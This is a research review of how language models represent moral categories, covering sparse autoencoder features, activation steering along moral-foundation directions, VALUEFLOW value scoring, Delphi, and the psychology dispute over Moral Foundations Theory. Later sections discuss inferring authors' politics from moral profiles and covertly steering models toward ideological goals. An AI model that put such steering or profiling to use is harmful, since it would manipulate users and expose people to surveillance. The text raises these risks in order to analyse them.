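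The search for moral features had a simpler flaw, which was that it mostly found detectors for the word "morally". A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few items from a large learned list, called features, in the hope that each has a clear meaning. Liga and colleagues had found dozens of features that were active on moral prompts and quiet on neutral ones, but the moral prompts ended in "is morally". The features responded nearly as strongly to a phrase about a harvest after steady rain when it also ended that way. Across all the descriptive pairs, their activity was 70 to 99% of its level on the moral pairs. When "morally" was missing from the moral pairs, it fell to between 1 and 33%.

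The features Yu and colleagues list raise a similar doubt, although people had checked the features' descriptions. One feature listed under care responds to low-calorie food, and one under authority responds to polite, expert-sounding answers. A vector can be close to a foundation's direction because of a topic or style that often accompanies that foundation.

The models may still be able to recognise a moral issue. Liga and colleagues gave each model five example sentences, then had it complete "… is a matter of" for every phrase, and compared the probabilities of words for the five standards, such as "morality" and "manners". The most probable standard matched the annotators' choice 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

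Topic alone doesn't explain this. Liga and colleagues also wrote 23 pairs of scenarios that differ only in who is at risk. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is mainly a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is mainly imprudent. In 84% of cases, the models gave the moral words more probability for the moral scenario than for its twin. Some other apparent signs of morality failed this test. In four Llama models, disabling certain neurons weakened moral verdicts by 5 to 9% and barely changed other verdicts, but on the paired scenarios it weakened both kinds about equally. Those neurons seem to respond to situations such as a risky car journey, whoever is at risk.

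Information about the standard did influence the verdicts somewhat. In eight of the smaller models, Liga and colleagues removed the direction associated with moral words from the model's internal vectors. The preference for the better version of moral pairs fell by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight, and the other preferences fell less or not at all. They derived the direction from the words rather than from the pairs, so it wasn't tailored to the test. A model can therefore identify something as a moral matter quite reliably and still reach its verdict in mostly the same way as it does for bad manners or a badly trimmed hedge.

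This result concerns the boundary of morality, which is Turiel's subject more than Haidt's. Liga and colleagues treated the 80 moral pairs as one category, although the pairs covered harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty. They did not test whether a model judges a betrayal differently from a fraud. Reblitz-Richardson tried removing the directions for individual foundations, but only as a preliminary check, and did not compare the effect with that of removing a random direction.

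### What a rival theory's labels would find

Like the clustering test, Yu and colleagues' method would very probably also succeed with Curry's seven cooperative domains. The method returns a direction for any two sets of sentences, and the direction will work on new text whenever the sets differ in some consistent way. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for tense, number and topic also reached 100% accuracy, so high accuracy doesn't show that a category is a moral foundation.

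A fair comparison would use cases that the theories categorise differently, such as property, which only Curry treats as a separate domain. If models separated theft from unfair division much more sharply than loyalty from authority, that would support Curry's list, at least as a description of moral language. The weak separation of loyalty and authority is a difficulty for both theories, since Curry also distinguishes loyalty to a group from deference to superiors.

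Yu and colleagues also argue that separate directions support pluralism over theories based on harm, such as Schein and Gray's dyadic morality. This doesn't follow, because dyadic morality only requires that people condemn different kinds of wrongs for the same reason. It doesn't predict a single direction for all moral text. Medical notes about broken legs and about flu are easy to tell apart, yet both describe illness. Similarly, texts about treason and incest will have different vectors even if their writers condemn both acts because they imagine a victim.

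The part that Reblitz-Richardson's six directions share is no more decisive, because a follower of Schein and Gray could call it perceived harm and a pluralist could call it moral relevance. Liga and colleagues' shared heads are weak support for a single moral mechanism, since they also help to judge hedges and statistics, where there's often no victim to imagine. Yu and colleagues leave open how their directions relate to dyadic morality, and warn that the distances between foundations don't directly test Moral Foundations Theory as an account of human judgement. A model would learn to separate betrayal from disgust regardless of how people judge them, because English has separate vocabularies for the two.

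An experiment on models could still distinguish the two theories. A researcher could use sentences unrelated to morality, such as descriptions of accidents in which victims are hurt more or less badly, to find a direction for perceived harm in a model's activations, then remove that direction while the model judges moral scenarios. If models judge as dyadic morality describes, their condemnation of purity violations should weaken about as much as their condemnation of cruelty. If models judge purity separately from harm, most of their condemnation of purity violations should remain.

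## What a theory adds in transparency and control

Many people who use a moral encoder have practical needs. A moderator may have to explain why a system flagged a post, and a developer may want a chatbot that defers less to authority. A built-in theory might let them compare the model's output with a published definition, trace a mistake to its source, or change how much weight the model gives to one named concern.

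### Two posts with the same score

Suppose post A reads "We should take in these refugees because children are dying in the camps", and post B reads "We should take in these refugees because they fought beside our soldiers." One model rates each post on a single scale from "don't" to "do". Another estimates how strongly each post appeals to each moral foundation, from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented.

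| Output | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall moral score | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Care | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fairness | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Loyalty | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A moderator can use the overall score to hide every post below a cut-off, and a researcher can use it to sort thousands of posts by how approving they sound, but neither can use it to tell A from B. The profile also lets the researcher find every post about refugees that appeals to loyalty.

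A reader can also dispute the profile. Park and colleagues' definition of loyalty refers to one's inner circle, so someone might object that foreign fighters are not part of it and that B is really about repaying a debt, which belongs under fairness. But such a definition helps only if people apply it in similar ways, and Hoover and colleagues' trained annotators often disagreed about purity.

Readers can also apply their own priorities. Someone who gives care a weight of 0.75 and loyalty 0.25 would score A at 0.70 and B at 0.30, and the opposite weights would reverse the scores. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lets people weight values this way when comparing language models. Its website scores 33 models on 27 dimensions from four value systems, and users choose which dimensions count and by how much. One option is a rule named after the philosopher John Rawls,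 which counts only a model's lowest score, so that a high score on one value can't make up for a low score on another.

But a profile doesn't replace the overall score. "Our own people come first, so turn them away" might also get 0.9 for loyalty, and its profile wouldn't show that it contradicts B.

### Tracing a mistake

When BERT's moral direction put eating meat next to cannibalism, nobody could find out why. Park and colleagues, by contrast, could trace one tweet their encoder misread to the word "obey" and another apparent error to the majority rule for labels. They could explain these cases because they had the labelled tweets, but the theory supplied the definitions they used to decide what counted as a mistake. The theory also suggests a remedy, such as adding more labelled tweets in which people refuse to obey.

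In VALUEFLOW, Kim and colleagues built this kind of checking into the scores. To measure how strongly an answer supports a value, they have another language model rank it among five reference texts that already have scores, and they repeat this three times with different texts. A user who doubts the result can read the texts ranked just above and below the answer. For the duty of justice, "reporting a cheater in college" scores 4.1 and "fire people who refuse to take a vaccine" scores −4.4. Anyone who disputes the second score, as many people would, can see exactly which text and score they disagree with. They would find it much harder to learn why the model ranked one text above another.

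### Steering by adding a vector

Steering changes a model's output without retraining it. While the model processes a prompt, the researcher adds a chosen vector to its internal vector at one layer:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* adds $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ to the model's internal vector $\mathbf{h}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction for a foundation, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the size and sign of the change. For example, if $\mathbf{h}$ is (3, 1), the care direction is (0, 1) and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the new vector is (3, 1.5). Later layers then receive a vector with more of whatever the second coordinate represents. A negative $\alpha$ would lower that coordinate instead.

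Some models have much longer internal vectors than others, so the same $\alpha$ is a smaller push relative to the vectors in those models. Yu and colleagues therefore expressed each push as a fraction of the average vector length at that layer. If the average length is 50, a relative push of 0.1 means an $\alpha$ of 5. They used relative pushes from −0.2 to 0.2.

To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues gave 14 models a moral questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 5. For each question, they averaged the ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, without having it write an answer. A model that gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4 scores 4.4. They then fitted a straight line to the scores for the foundation they were steering.

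In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, at least one layer gave a rising line that explained at least 90% of the variation. The exceptions were care and authority in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 30B.

The straight lines are not very surprising, because almost any smooth system responds roughly in proportion to a small push, and Yu and colleagues searched every layer for one where the response went the right way. The size of the effect is more informative. They report a slope of 0.41 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 1.42 for the instruction-tuned version, which imply rises of 0.08 and 0.28 points on the five-point scale at the strongest push. Instruction tuning raised Mistral 7B's slope from 0.13 to 2.62, and the implied rise from 0.03 points to 0.52, but it made the four Qwen models two to four times harder to steer. The effect also differed between foundations, with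 authority in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B responding less than a fifth as strongly as care to a push of the same size.

The count of 68 also uses only the score for the foundation being steered. A direction that made the model agree with every item would pass, because it would raise all the scores.

Steering did little damage to the models' general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, none of the 11 models tested lost more than 2.25 percentage points within this range of pushes. (The instruction-tuned Qwen3 30B got only 26.45% before any steering, and guessing gets 25%, so the test had almost nothing to measure in that model.)

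### Ten features instead of one direction

Yu and colleagues also tried steering with the smaller features found by sparse autoencoders. For each foundation, they chose the ten features closest to the foundation's direction, added those features' directions together and scaled the sum to length 1. In 17 of the 20 combinations of four models and five foundations, steering with the result moved the matching questionnaire score more than the original direction did.

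The stronger effect sometimes came with lower scores on MMLU. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B lost up to 3.45 points with the features, compared with 0.60 with the original direction. The other three models lost no more than 1.3 points.

In the same Llama model, the features shifted loyalty, which the original direction had barely moved. Yet when Yu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to describe the features near each foundation, it did not confidently identify any of them as being about loyalty in any of the four models. They attribute this to the limited sample of 50,000 web documents from which they drew examples. A developer could turn loyalty up in this model without being able to explain what the adjustment consists of.

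### What else moves

Strengthening one moral concern in a model may change others. To test this, Yu and colleagues steered models along the difference between care and authority and gave them two more questionnaires. One measured Schwartz's values, and the other was a single question about political views, answered on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

They expected a push towards care to raise universalism and benevolence and to lower tradition and conformity, and it did in 43 of 56 cases. A tendency to agree more with every item can't explain this, because the scores are relative to each model's average answer. The direction therefore seems to affect more than answers to the moral questionnaire, at least in most models.

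The political result is much weaker than the paper's main text suggests. Yu and colleagues predicted that the same push would make the models describe themselves as more liberal, but only four of the 14 did. Six moved slightly towards conservative, and four hardly moved. Three of the four successes were base versions of Qwen2.5, where the strongest push lowered the score by 0.12 to 0.14 points. Yu and colleagues point out that a single question is a noisy measure and that instruction-tuned models may have learned to avoid declaring their politics. Still, a developer who adjusts care in those Qwen models would also change the models' stated politics, probably without intending to.

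### From questionnaires to conduct

Yao and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored very high on questionnaires about moral judgements and moral foundations, but much lower when the researchers assessed the models' responses to realistic prompts. The prompts were probably also harder, since they were meant to draw out a model's values. Even so, a high questionnaire score is poor evidence of how a model will behave.

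Kim and colleagues tested vector steering on written answers instead of ratings. They derived vectors for Schwartz's values in Qwen3 32B, applied them at many strengths, both positive and negative, and reported the largest effect of each. The answers shifted on some values, but overall control was limited. Because the theory, model and method of finding vectors were different, these results don't contradict Yu and colleagues' results, but they suggest that a vector that reliably changes a rating may have much less effect on a written answer.

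Written answers are not conduct in the full sense. In one of Kim and colleagues' scenarios, the model chooses between donating to charity and keeping a luxury it has been saving for, but no money changes hands. Evidence of control over conduct would have to come from a task with real choices, such as an assistant that decides whose request to handle first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly measure effects on refusals, bias or toxicity, which would matter to anyone steering a public chatbot.

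### How precisely VALUEFLOW can set a value

Kim and colleagues wanted to set both the direction and the strength of a value, for several theories at once. They began with an embedding space trained on labelled texts. Each label gives the text's path through a theory's hierarchy, such as self-transcendence, then benevolence, then caring, and whether the text supports or opposes the value. They chose each path by a vote among seven language models, and people settled the cases that remained unclear. Contrastive training pulls together texts on the same side that share the first step of a path, and pulls them together again for each further step they share, so those with the same full path tend to end up closest.

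A second round of training connects the theories. Kim and colleagues grouped texts from all the theories into 274 typical situations, such as "Telling a lie to protect someone's emotions", and trained the model to place each text closer to the situation it matched. In the resulting space, care lies near beneficence, one of the duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, and authority lies near Schwartz's conformity and security. A user can therefore see roughly how one theory's categories correspond to another's.

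Strength needed a separate scale. When Kim and colleagues asked several models to rate texts from −10 to 10, the models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value in 48% of cases. So they had models compare two texts at a time, and gave each text a strength $\theta$ that best explained the results:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}}$$

If text A wins 73% of its comparisons with text B, its strength is about 1 higher. If it wins 88%, its strength is about 2 higher. Rescaling these strengths gave the reference texts their scores. Using rankings reduced disagreements about direction to 29%, which is still a lot. The final scores differed from people's ratings by an average of 1.4 points on the 20-point range. Each value has its own scale, so a 5 for care and a 5 for loyalty don't mean equal strength.

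Kim and colleagues steered the models mainly with prompts. They told ten models, most of them released in 2025, to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. The table gives average scores for four of Schwartz's values on everyday scenarios.

| Value | Prompt to reject it | Prompt to value it |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | −3.3 | 6.5 |
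| Humility | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Conformity | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Face (public image) | 5.1 | 7.6 |

Only benevolence can be adjusted both up and down. When the model was prompted to reject conformity, its answers still clearly supported it. When Kim and colleagues prompted it to reject conformity's two parts instead, obeying rules and not upsetting other people, the score fell to −1.7. Describing what conformity involves was evidently more effective than naming it.

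Setting several values at once is harder still. The effects of similar values, such as benevolence and universalism, roughly add up, but when values are opposed, one tends to prevail. When Kim and colleagues set five values together, the one marked "strongly values" dominated, and those marked for rejection mostly just weakened. In conversations of 100 turns, an instruction about benevolence given only at the start also gradually lost its influence.

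Some models refuse certain steering instructions. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, declined to play a person who rejects the well-being of those close to them, because this could normalise harmful attitudes. Such a refusal is a failure of control in a steering experiment, but many developers would consider it the right response. On this evidence, a developer can usually strengthen a value and sometimes weaken it, but can't reliably set its strength to a chosen number.

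### When the name misleads

A dimension named "care" may partly track a topic or a style of writing, just as some supposedly moral features turned out to detect the word "morally". In Llama 3.1 8B, one feature that Yu and colleagues list under fairness responds to discussions of the strength of a study's evidence. A developer who turned fairness down to make the model criticize inequality less might also make it less careful about evidence.

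The name makes such problems easier to miss, because someone who finds a direction called "care" may assume they already know what it does, when they would have tested an unlabelled one to find out. A sensible check would use pairs of texts that share a topic but raise different concerns, and pairs that raise the same concern in different words. For steering, the developer would also need to measure whether the foundations they meant to leave alone had changed.

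Even a correct name doesn't determine what a model will do. Kim and colleagues told models to reject the well-being of people close to them and then asked about the donation. GPT-4.1 kept the money for itself, while Qwen3 32B gave it to charity, reasoning that the people it cared about should suffer for its choices.

### When a single score is enough

A theory may add little to filtering. Schramowski and colleagues used a single moral direction to more than halve the chance that a model would continue an abusive prompt with toxic text. People who only want to block abuse on a website don't need to know whether an insult violates care or purity.

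A profile of separate moral scores is useful when only some kinds of disapproved text should be removed. A forum for political organisers might want to remove cruelty but keep calls to defy the government. A single score could easily penalise both, while separate scores for harm and subversion would let the forum treat them differently.

But adding detectors also means wrongly flagging more harmless posts. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5% of harmless posts, and their errors are independent, together they flag $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A filter that used only the harm and degradation detectors would flag about 10%. Park and colleagues suggest that their embedding space could help generate morally aligned text, but they did not test this, so it is unclear whether separate foundations would filter better than one direction.

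### Reading the author instead of the text

The same profile that explains a post can help someone guess its author's politics, because American liberals and conservatives tend to rely on different foundations. Park and colleagues warn about this misuse. An employer or a government could use the embedding space to identify people with particular views and discriminate against them.

Poor accuracy on single posts gives little protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of conservatives' posts appeal to loyalty and 20% of liberals' do. One loyalty post from an author who is equally likely to be either raises the odds of "conservative" to only 3 to 2. If 15 of the author's 50 posts appeal to loyalty, the odds are

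$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.2}\right)^{15}\left(\frac{0.7}{0.8}\right)^{35} \approx 4$$

to 1. With 60 out of 200, they are about 280 to 1. Real posts by one person are not independent, so the odds would rise more slowly, but a weak clue still becomes a strong one when there is enough text. A profiler could train a classifier on political labels directly, without any moral theory. The theory makes the job easier by providing a ready-made set of clues that also appear in posts about hurricanes or school rules.

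Profiles can also help someone tailor a message. Kim and colleagues used 5% of the data from a collection of American opinion surveys to build value profiles for 22 demographic groups, including supporters of each party. They then had three models use the profiles to predict each group's most common answers. Average accuracy rose by 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points compared with giving the models only the group's name. For political parties, the change ranged from −0.9 to 2.8 points, perhaps because the models had already learned a good deal about how each party's supporters answer.

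Someone could combine such a profile with steering to produce arguments that appeal to a reader's particular concerns. A charity might use this method to explain its work to people who care most about loyalty, but a propagandist could use it too. Yu and colleagues warn that someone could use steering to serve an ideological goal without telling users. Kim and colleagues prohibit the use of their data and code for surveillance and political manipulation, but people can ignore those terms. Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing average profiles for each side of a debate and discarding those of individual authors.

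## What happens if the built-in theory is wrong or incomplete

Anyone who uses a moral profile assumes that its list of categories is good. Psychologists disagree about whether the five moral foundations are a good list, and training an encoder on them copies any mistakes in the list into the embedding space.

### Whether people condemn acts that harm nobody

The fiercest dispute is about purity. Moral Foundations Theory treats purity as separate from harm, so its supporters look for acts that people condemn without seeing a victim. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) describes a well-known attempt, in which Haidt and colleagues told people in the United States and Brazil about a family that cooked and ate its dog after a car killed it. People whose morality centred on harm and individual rights seldom called this wrong, unlike people who relied more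 on community or religion.

In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray object that such stories are bizarre, so people may be reacting to their oddness. They add that the researchers themselves decided nobody was harmed. Participants in later studies saw substantial harm in these supposedly harmless acts.

Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, question whether purity is a single concern. They reviewed 158 articles and found about nine meanings of purity, including avoiding germs, controlling one's desires and respecting God. The average article used three or four of these meanings, and 116 articles defined purity one way and measured it another. The table gives average ratings from a study they cite, in which people judged how similar sample violations were to one another and how well they fitted the definition of their category.

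| Kind of violation | Similarity to others of its kind | Fit with its definition |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2.76 | 1.91 |
| Loyalty | 2.89 | 1.17 |
| Purity | 2.27 | 0.55 |

Gray and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.89 between people's ratings of how harmful and how impure various acts were. People even rated the acts chosen as harmful more impure than the acts chosen as impure. These results may partly reflect people using "impure" to mean "very bad". If so, the question is a poor measure of purity, and people could still have a concern about purity separate from harm.

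Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto defend their theory in *Volkswagen Moral Psychology*, a post on the blog of SPSP, a society of social psychologists. They accuse Gray and his colleagues of testing the modest claim that harm is the most common moral concern, then claiming that all moral judgement comes down to harm. Haidt and colleagues accept the modest claim, at least for Western cultures. They also say their foundations describe how people are born ready to moralise certain kinds of concern, not five sealed-off mechanisms, so one act can easily seem both harmful and impure.

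Schein and Gray found few differences between liberals and conservatives in seven experiments, but Haidt and colleagues point out that the samples had only 79 to 111 people and that Schein and Gray counted moderates as conservatives. A real difference could easily go undetected in such data. Haidt and colleagues also argue that if conservatives see harm where liberals don't, somebody still has to explain why.

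Whether harm or disgust better predicts moral judgement can depend on which people are compared, as a dispute over genetically modified food shows. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, argued that opponents condemn the food because they think it is dangerous, and that harm predicts moral judgement 30 times better than disgust. Inbar and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Gray & Schein (2016)*, objected that this treated all opposition as moral. They compared absolute opponents, who would reject the food whatever its risks and benefits, with other opponents. Each additional standard deviation of disgust multiplied the odds of being an absolute opponent by about 1.7, compared with about 1.35 for perceived risk. On their measure of relative weight, disgust counted 2.7 times as much as risk. The two results may be compatible, since perceived harm could explain why people object at all,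 and disgust could explain why some refuse any compromise.

Newer work examines why people see harm in different things. Womick, Kubin and colleagues, in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, report twelve studies of whom people consider especially vulnerable. The possible victims fell into four clusters: the environment, the powerful, the divine and "the Othered". Assumptions about each cluster's vulnerability explained the link between politics and moral judgement, usually better than moral foundations did. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, similarly argue that people everywhere perceive harm based on intention, causation and suffering, but that culture shapes what they see as harmful.

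However, some results suggest that harm does not underlie all five moral foundations. In *The Interplay Between Absolute Language and Moral Reasoning* (2021), the effect of absolute wording on people's support for care and fairness depended on their scores on a largely harm-based measure of moral reasoning, but its effect on their support for the other foundations did not. If harm underlay all five, the scores should have mattered for all five. *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* (2018) suggests that Moral Foundations Theory may give purity too much weight and that an account based only on harm may be too restrictive.

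The evidence makes purity the least trustworthy of the five labels, though it doesn't show that every moral judgement depends on harm. Examples of purity are also scarce. Gray and colleagues cite an analysis in which 45% of political advertisements used the language of harm and 3% used the language of purity.

### Whether the same list works everywhere

Factor studies test the list with questionnaires. If loyalty is a single concern, people who agree with one statement about loyalty should tend to agree with the others. Cronbach's alpha summarises how well a set of $k$ items holds together. If the items vary about equally, it is

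$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\bar{r}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average correlation between two items. The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has six items per foundation. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, cite alphas from 0.24 for loyalty to 0.69 for fairness. With six items, these imply average correlations of about 0.05 and 0.27. In the loyalty case, someone's answer to one item is almost no guide to their answer to another.

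The five factors fitted large samples that were mostly American, but they have fitted poorly in other countries. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers could not get the five-factor model to converge on data from 27 countries. A comparison of Iran with the United States also failed a test of measurement invariance, which means that equal scores in the two countries may not indicate equal concern. The fit also varies within countries. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Davis and colleagues, who found that the theory did not replicate well in Black samples.

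The fault may lie in the questions rather than the theory. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* (2023) gave 1,496 Dutch-speaking students two questionnaires based on the same five foundations. The expected factors appeared in one but not in the other, which was a shortened version of the original. In the shortened version, answers about sanctity and fairness were very highly correlated. Zangari and colleagues describe a Swedish study in which five factors fitted better than two or three, though not especially well.

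In 2023, Mohammad Atari, Haidt and colleagues published a revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), liberals valued equality more and conservatives valued proportionality more. A single fairness score would average the two and hide this disagreement.

The new version seems more reliable, though not equally for every foundation. In *The immorality of too much money* (2025), a study of 20 nations, the new version's alpha for care was 0.86 in Argentina and 0.88 in Belgium, but for purity it was 0.68 in both. The samples also remain selective. As PsyPost notes, Atari and colleagues surveyed 25 populations but reached only people educated enough to complete an online survey.

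Supporters of the theory always treated its list as provisional, but an encoder trained on the old list of ten moral elements still has a single region for fairness.

### A deserter and his brother

A missing category changes how annotators label a sentence. In Curry's theory of morality as cooperation, "You don't hand your own brother over to the army, even if he deserted" is plainly about family. The five foundations have no separate category for family, so an annotator using them has to put the sentence somewhere else.

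Betrayal is the obvious choice, since the speaker forbids turning against someone close. An annotator who thinks first of what the army might do to the brother could choose harm, and one who notices the defiance of the army could choose subversion. Each choice is reasonable, but none records that the obligation exists because the two men are brothers.

A second sentence might be "You don't desert your unit, even for your own brother." This is also about betrayal, so the two sentences can form a positive pair in contrastive training. The encoder then learns to treat them as morally alike, although the first speaker protects the deserter and the second condemns him.

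In a toy embedding space, the first coordinate might measure how strongly a sentence appeals to group loyalty, and the second might be positive for family and negative for country. Suppose a sentence about family starts at (3, 4) and one about country at (3, −4), so their cosine similarity is −0.28. If training shrinks the second coordinate to a quarter, they move to (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their similarity rises to 0.8. A probe could still distinguish them by the sign of the second coordinate, but a search for similar sentences would now return them together. If training shrank that coordinate to zero, a probe could no longer distinguish them either.

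Supporters of Moral Foundations Theory can take this into account. Musa and colleagues mention evidence that loyalty divides into loyalty to a group and loyalty to a country, and they list ownership, honour and liberty among the foundations that researchers have proposed. An ownership label would let annotators classify claims such as "We were here first."

But changing the list doesn't end the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues tested Curry's categories on texts including an old account of marriage in Lapland, which says couples keep the marriage bond "very Sacred and Chaste". GPT-4o-mini labelled it as family, but the human annotators did not. People using the five foundations would probably have chosen purity because of the words "sacred" and "chaste".

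### Concerns merged, split or forced apart

A category can also be too broad. "Everyone should get the same bonus" and "Whoever did the most work should get the biggest bonus" both appeal to fairness, so training on a single fairness label teaches the encoder to represent them similarly. A researcher using the encoder to compare two parties might conclude that they agree because they appeal to fairness equally often, even though one means equality and the other proportionality.

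If Schein and Gray are right, the labels also have the opposite flaw of dividing one concern in two. Annotators would probably label "Those filthy websites are corrupting our children" as degradation and "Those websites are hurting our children" as harm. Because negatives are taken from other foundations, training could then push the two sentences apart, even if both writers are thinking of the same injured child. The encoder would learn to separate words like "filthy" from words like "hurting", and the two clusters would look like a success for the theory.

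Training can also hide a real connection between two concerns. Suppose 100 texts include 45 that appeal to both harm and purity, 5 that appeal only to harm, 5 that appeal only to purity and 45 that appeal to neither. The correlation between the two concerns is

$$\frac{45\times45-5\times5}{50\times50}=0.8$$

To teach the encoder the difference between harm and purity, though, a researcher needs texts that involve one without the other. Only the ten exceptional texts qualify, and none of those that involve harm also involve purity. An encoder trained on these texts may place the two concerns far apart, and anyone who later measures the distance could take it as evidence that people keep them separate.

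### How a label comes to look like a discovery

Reification is the mistake of treating a category people invented for convenience as something they discovered in the world. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* warns psychologists not to confuse lists of values compiled by researchers with the basic processes of the mind. Machine learning makes this mistake easier to make. Someone groups several concerns under the name "purity", annotators use the name as a label, and engineers give the label its own output in a model. Once a benchmark reports a precise purity score, few readers will question whether purity is a single thing that can be measured.

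A measure of a moral dimension may also partly measure the judgement it is meant to predict. Gray and colleagues point out that the Moral Foundations Dictionary lists "sick" and "whore" under purity, and cite a study in which ratings based on synonyms for impurity often correlated above 0.87 with ratings of immorality. If a model's purity dimension rests on such words, a finding that purity predicts condemnation may be largely circular.

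In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) translated the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary from English to score models' moral reasoning in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Scores were consistently lowest in Hindi. The models may have used less moral language in Hindi, but the translated dictionary could also have missed moral vocabulary that Hindi speakers use. Because the dictionary covers only five foundations, scoring with it could not have detected a sixth in any language.

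When a theory is widely used, its popularity starts to count as evidence for it. Zangari and colleagues say Moral Foundations Theory is widely regarded as robust and versatile, and consider it particularly suitable for multicultural applications. Chen and colleagues suggest that one reason some theories are used more than others is that they come with annotated data. A computer scientist who needs 35,000 labelled tweets can find them for the moral foundations but not for dyadic morality. Each new model trained on those tweets makes Moral Foundations Theory look better established.

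Such clusters are weak evidence that the foundations are real. Suppose an encoder trained on the labels has a 95% chance of forming clusters if the foundations are real and a 90% chance if they are only labels that people can apply consistently. Seeing the clusters then multiplies the odds in favour of the foundations by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Ten independent successes would multiply the odds by only about 1.7, and ten studies of the same corpus are far from independent.

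### Results that would count against the theory

A more informative test would be one the theory could fail. Researchers could collect verdicts on new sentences and compare how well two kinds of profile predict them. One would describe each sentence by the five foundations and the other by its possible victims. Before reading the sentences, participants would say how much they care about each foundation and how vulnerable they think each victim is. If victims were the better predictor of new participants' verdicts, as they usually were in the studies by Womick and colleagues, the foundations would be the worse choice for a model of moral judgement, though they might still be useful for describing rhetoric.

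This test would also expose a limit of any encoder whose only input is text. According to Womick and colleagues, liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable groups and oppressors, while conservatives see vulnerability as more evenly spread among individuals. Two readers can therefore see different victims in the same sentence, and the sentence's vector could not show which victim a particular reader will see.

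Curry's list allows a narrower test. Researchers could take sentences that annotators labelled as loyalty or betrayal, like the two about the deserter, and sort them by whether they concern family or group. They could then compare how readers who put their family first and readers who put their country first judge each kind. If the two sets of readers agree on both kinds, the distinction is unnecessary. If they disagree, an encoder with a single loyalty category is missing something that affects moral judgement.

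Tests in other cultures are most convincing when researchers commit to their methods and predictions beforehand. Musa and colleagues published their plan for a German version of the MFQ-2 before collecting any data. They intend to recruit about 1,200 people, explore the factors in one half of the sample and check the result in the other. They have stated how well the six-factor model must fit, and they will compare it with a seven-factor model that splits loyalty in two. They also predict that conservatism will correlate at least 0.15 with proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They promise to report the full six-factor model however badly it fits. Germany is still a Western country, so success there would be little evidence that the model fits in Iran.

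An equivalent plan for an encoder would need sentences and judgements from speakers of another language. Translating English examples is cheaper but may mislead. Farid and colleagues found that, in translated scenarios, words associated with care predicted whether models would permit an action in four of six languages. When they used judgements collected in each language and the moral values of the people who gave them, care was not a significant predictor in any language. The two analyses measured care differently, so translation may not fully explain the difference in results.

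### Why leaving the theory out doesn't remove bias

A developer might therefore avoid theories and train only on people's judgements. Delphi was built in roughly this way, by training on 1.7 million everyday judgements. Fraser and colleagues gave it moral questionnaires to find out what principles it had learned.

They had to adapt the questions because Delphi could only answer that something was good, bad or discretionary. Delphi agreed with every statement in one part of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, so to separate the foundations, they counted how often it rejected milder opposites of those statements, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history." This measure is rather indirect, since a foundation could score low just because Delphi handled words like "rarely" and "sometimes" badly.

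Delphi's answers ranked care and fairness highest and loyalty lowest. On another questionnaire, they put personal autonomy above religion and community. They supported counting everyone's welfare equally, but not harming one person for a greater good. Psychologists have found similar priorities among young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, and Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi tends to mirror the groups that supplied most of its judgements. They had to infer who those annotators were, partly from surveys of the site that recruited them, so they could match Delphi only to groups, not to known individuals.

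Delphi's ranking of care above loyalty came from the choice of annotators and from combining their answers into one verdict, which tends to remove minority views. Nobody had specified this ranking. An early version of Delphi responded to "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and a later one with "It's acceptable". Neither answer represents the split in a country where a poll cited by Fraser and colleagues found that 59% wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal.

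Newer models have similar problems. Farid and colleagues compared 13 models with judgements collected separately in six languages. The models' average F1 was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Weaker general ability in Hindi may explain part of the gap, but Hindi-speaking users still get a poorer match.

A built-in theory doesn't remove this bias, because annotators' own views still affect how they apply its labels. In Delphi's case, a theory did provide a way to detect the bias after training, but the questionnaires were imperfect even for that. Delphi's high score for autonomy suggested that it would tolerate the family that ate its dog, but it condemned that story and four others like it. It also condemned 11 of 16 acts that were merely strange, such as putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. Delphi may have been reacting to oddness, much as Schein and Gray suspect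 people do, and a profile of five foundations doesn't measure that.

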